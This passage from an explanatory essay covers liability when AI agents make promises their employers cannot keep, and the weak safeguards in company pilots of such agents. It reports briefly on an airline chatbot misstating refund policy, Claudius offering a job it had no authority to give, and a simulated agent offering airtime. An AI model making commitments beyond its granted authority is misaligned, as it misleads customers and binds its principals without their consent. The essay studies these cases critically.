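National contract and consumer law mostly determines who pays when an agent promises something its employer can't deliver. The AI Act doesn't settle the question. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger who had relied on the airline's website chatbot. The chatbot had wrongly said that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

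The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. But the reasoning is likely to appeal to them, because the company chose to have a chatbot answer customers, and only the company could check those answers against its policy.

Agents with job titles could make such claims easier to win. In many legal systems, a promise can bind a company if the company gave the other side good reason to think the sender was allowed to make it. In the simulated television station, the advertiser received an offer of airtime from an agent called the programming director. A real advertiser in that position would have a better argument than one who got the same offer from a website's help window.

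A claim can also be weaker if the person knew that the agent lacked authority. When Claudius offered an Anthropic employee a job as security officer, the employee knew that Claudius ran a snack shop and had no power to hire. An employer can reduce the risk by stating in the agent's messages what the agent may agree to, and by requiring human approval for any offer. Whether the employer can recover its losses from the agent's supplier depends on the contract between them.

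### A pilot is not a clinical study

The company trials mostly lacked the safeguards that researchers use when they test a treatment on people. Those researchers usually decide in advance what to measure and when to stop. They often have outsiders check the results, and they look for harm that nobody reported. Most of the companies reported on their own agents, and even Google's separate team of interviewers did not count errors. Alibaba's trial had the most independent analysis, because outside researchers did most of it.

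None of the companies appears to have published a preset rule for ending its trial. Such a rule would help because, without a limit set beforehand, no particular loss counts as a reason to stop. Luna, for example, was told to make a profit and had used up nearly $40,000 by September, but Andon Labs says it never expected the shop to be profitable.

A small company can fairly reply that it is running a pilot, not a clinical study. Ivy's known mistakes were limited to some slow answers and a few awkward messages, and a firm with ten employees can't be expected to pay an outside evaluator to review tasks like sending birthday wishes. It also needs to fix faults as it finds them. Under a strict protocol, Asanify might have had to wait until the end of the week to fix its name-matching problem.

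This is a good argument against paying for a clinical study, but the most useful safeguards are cheap. A stopping rule can be a single sentence, such as "We will switch the agent off if it gives one employee's data to another." A company can choose its measures in advance and still change the agent's instructions later, as long as it records when it did so.

Looking for missed problems also takes little time. At two minutes each, reading 50 random conversations that the agent finished without a human takes an hour and forty minutes. If the agent mishandles 5% of such conversations and the reader recognises every mistake, the reader has a 92% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the agent mishandles 1%, the chance is only about 40%, so the company would need to repeat the exercise for several weeks.

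An outside evaluator is worth the money when an agent helps to hire or dismiss people, because a mistake can deprive somebody of a job and the company has an interest in defending its decision. Employers of any size handle consent worse than medicine does. A patient can normally refuse to join a study and still receive treatment, whereas some of Luna's applicants did not even know they were in an experiment.
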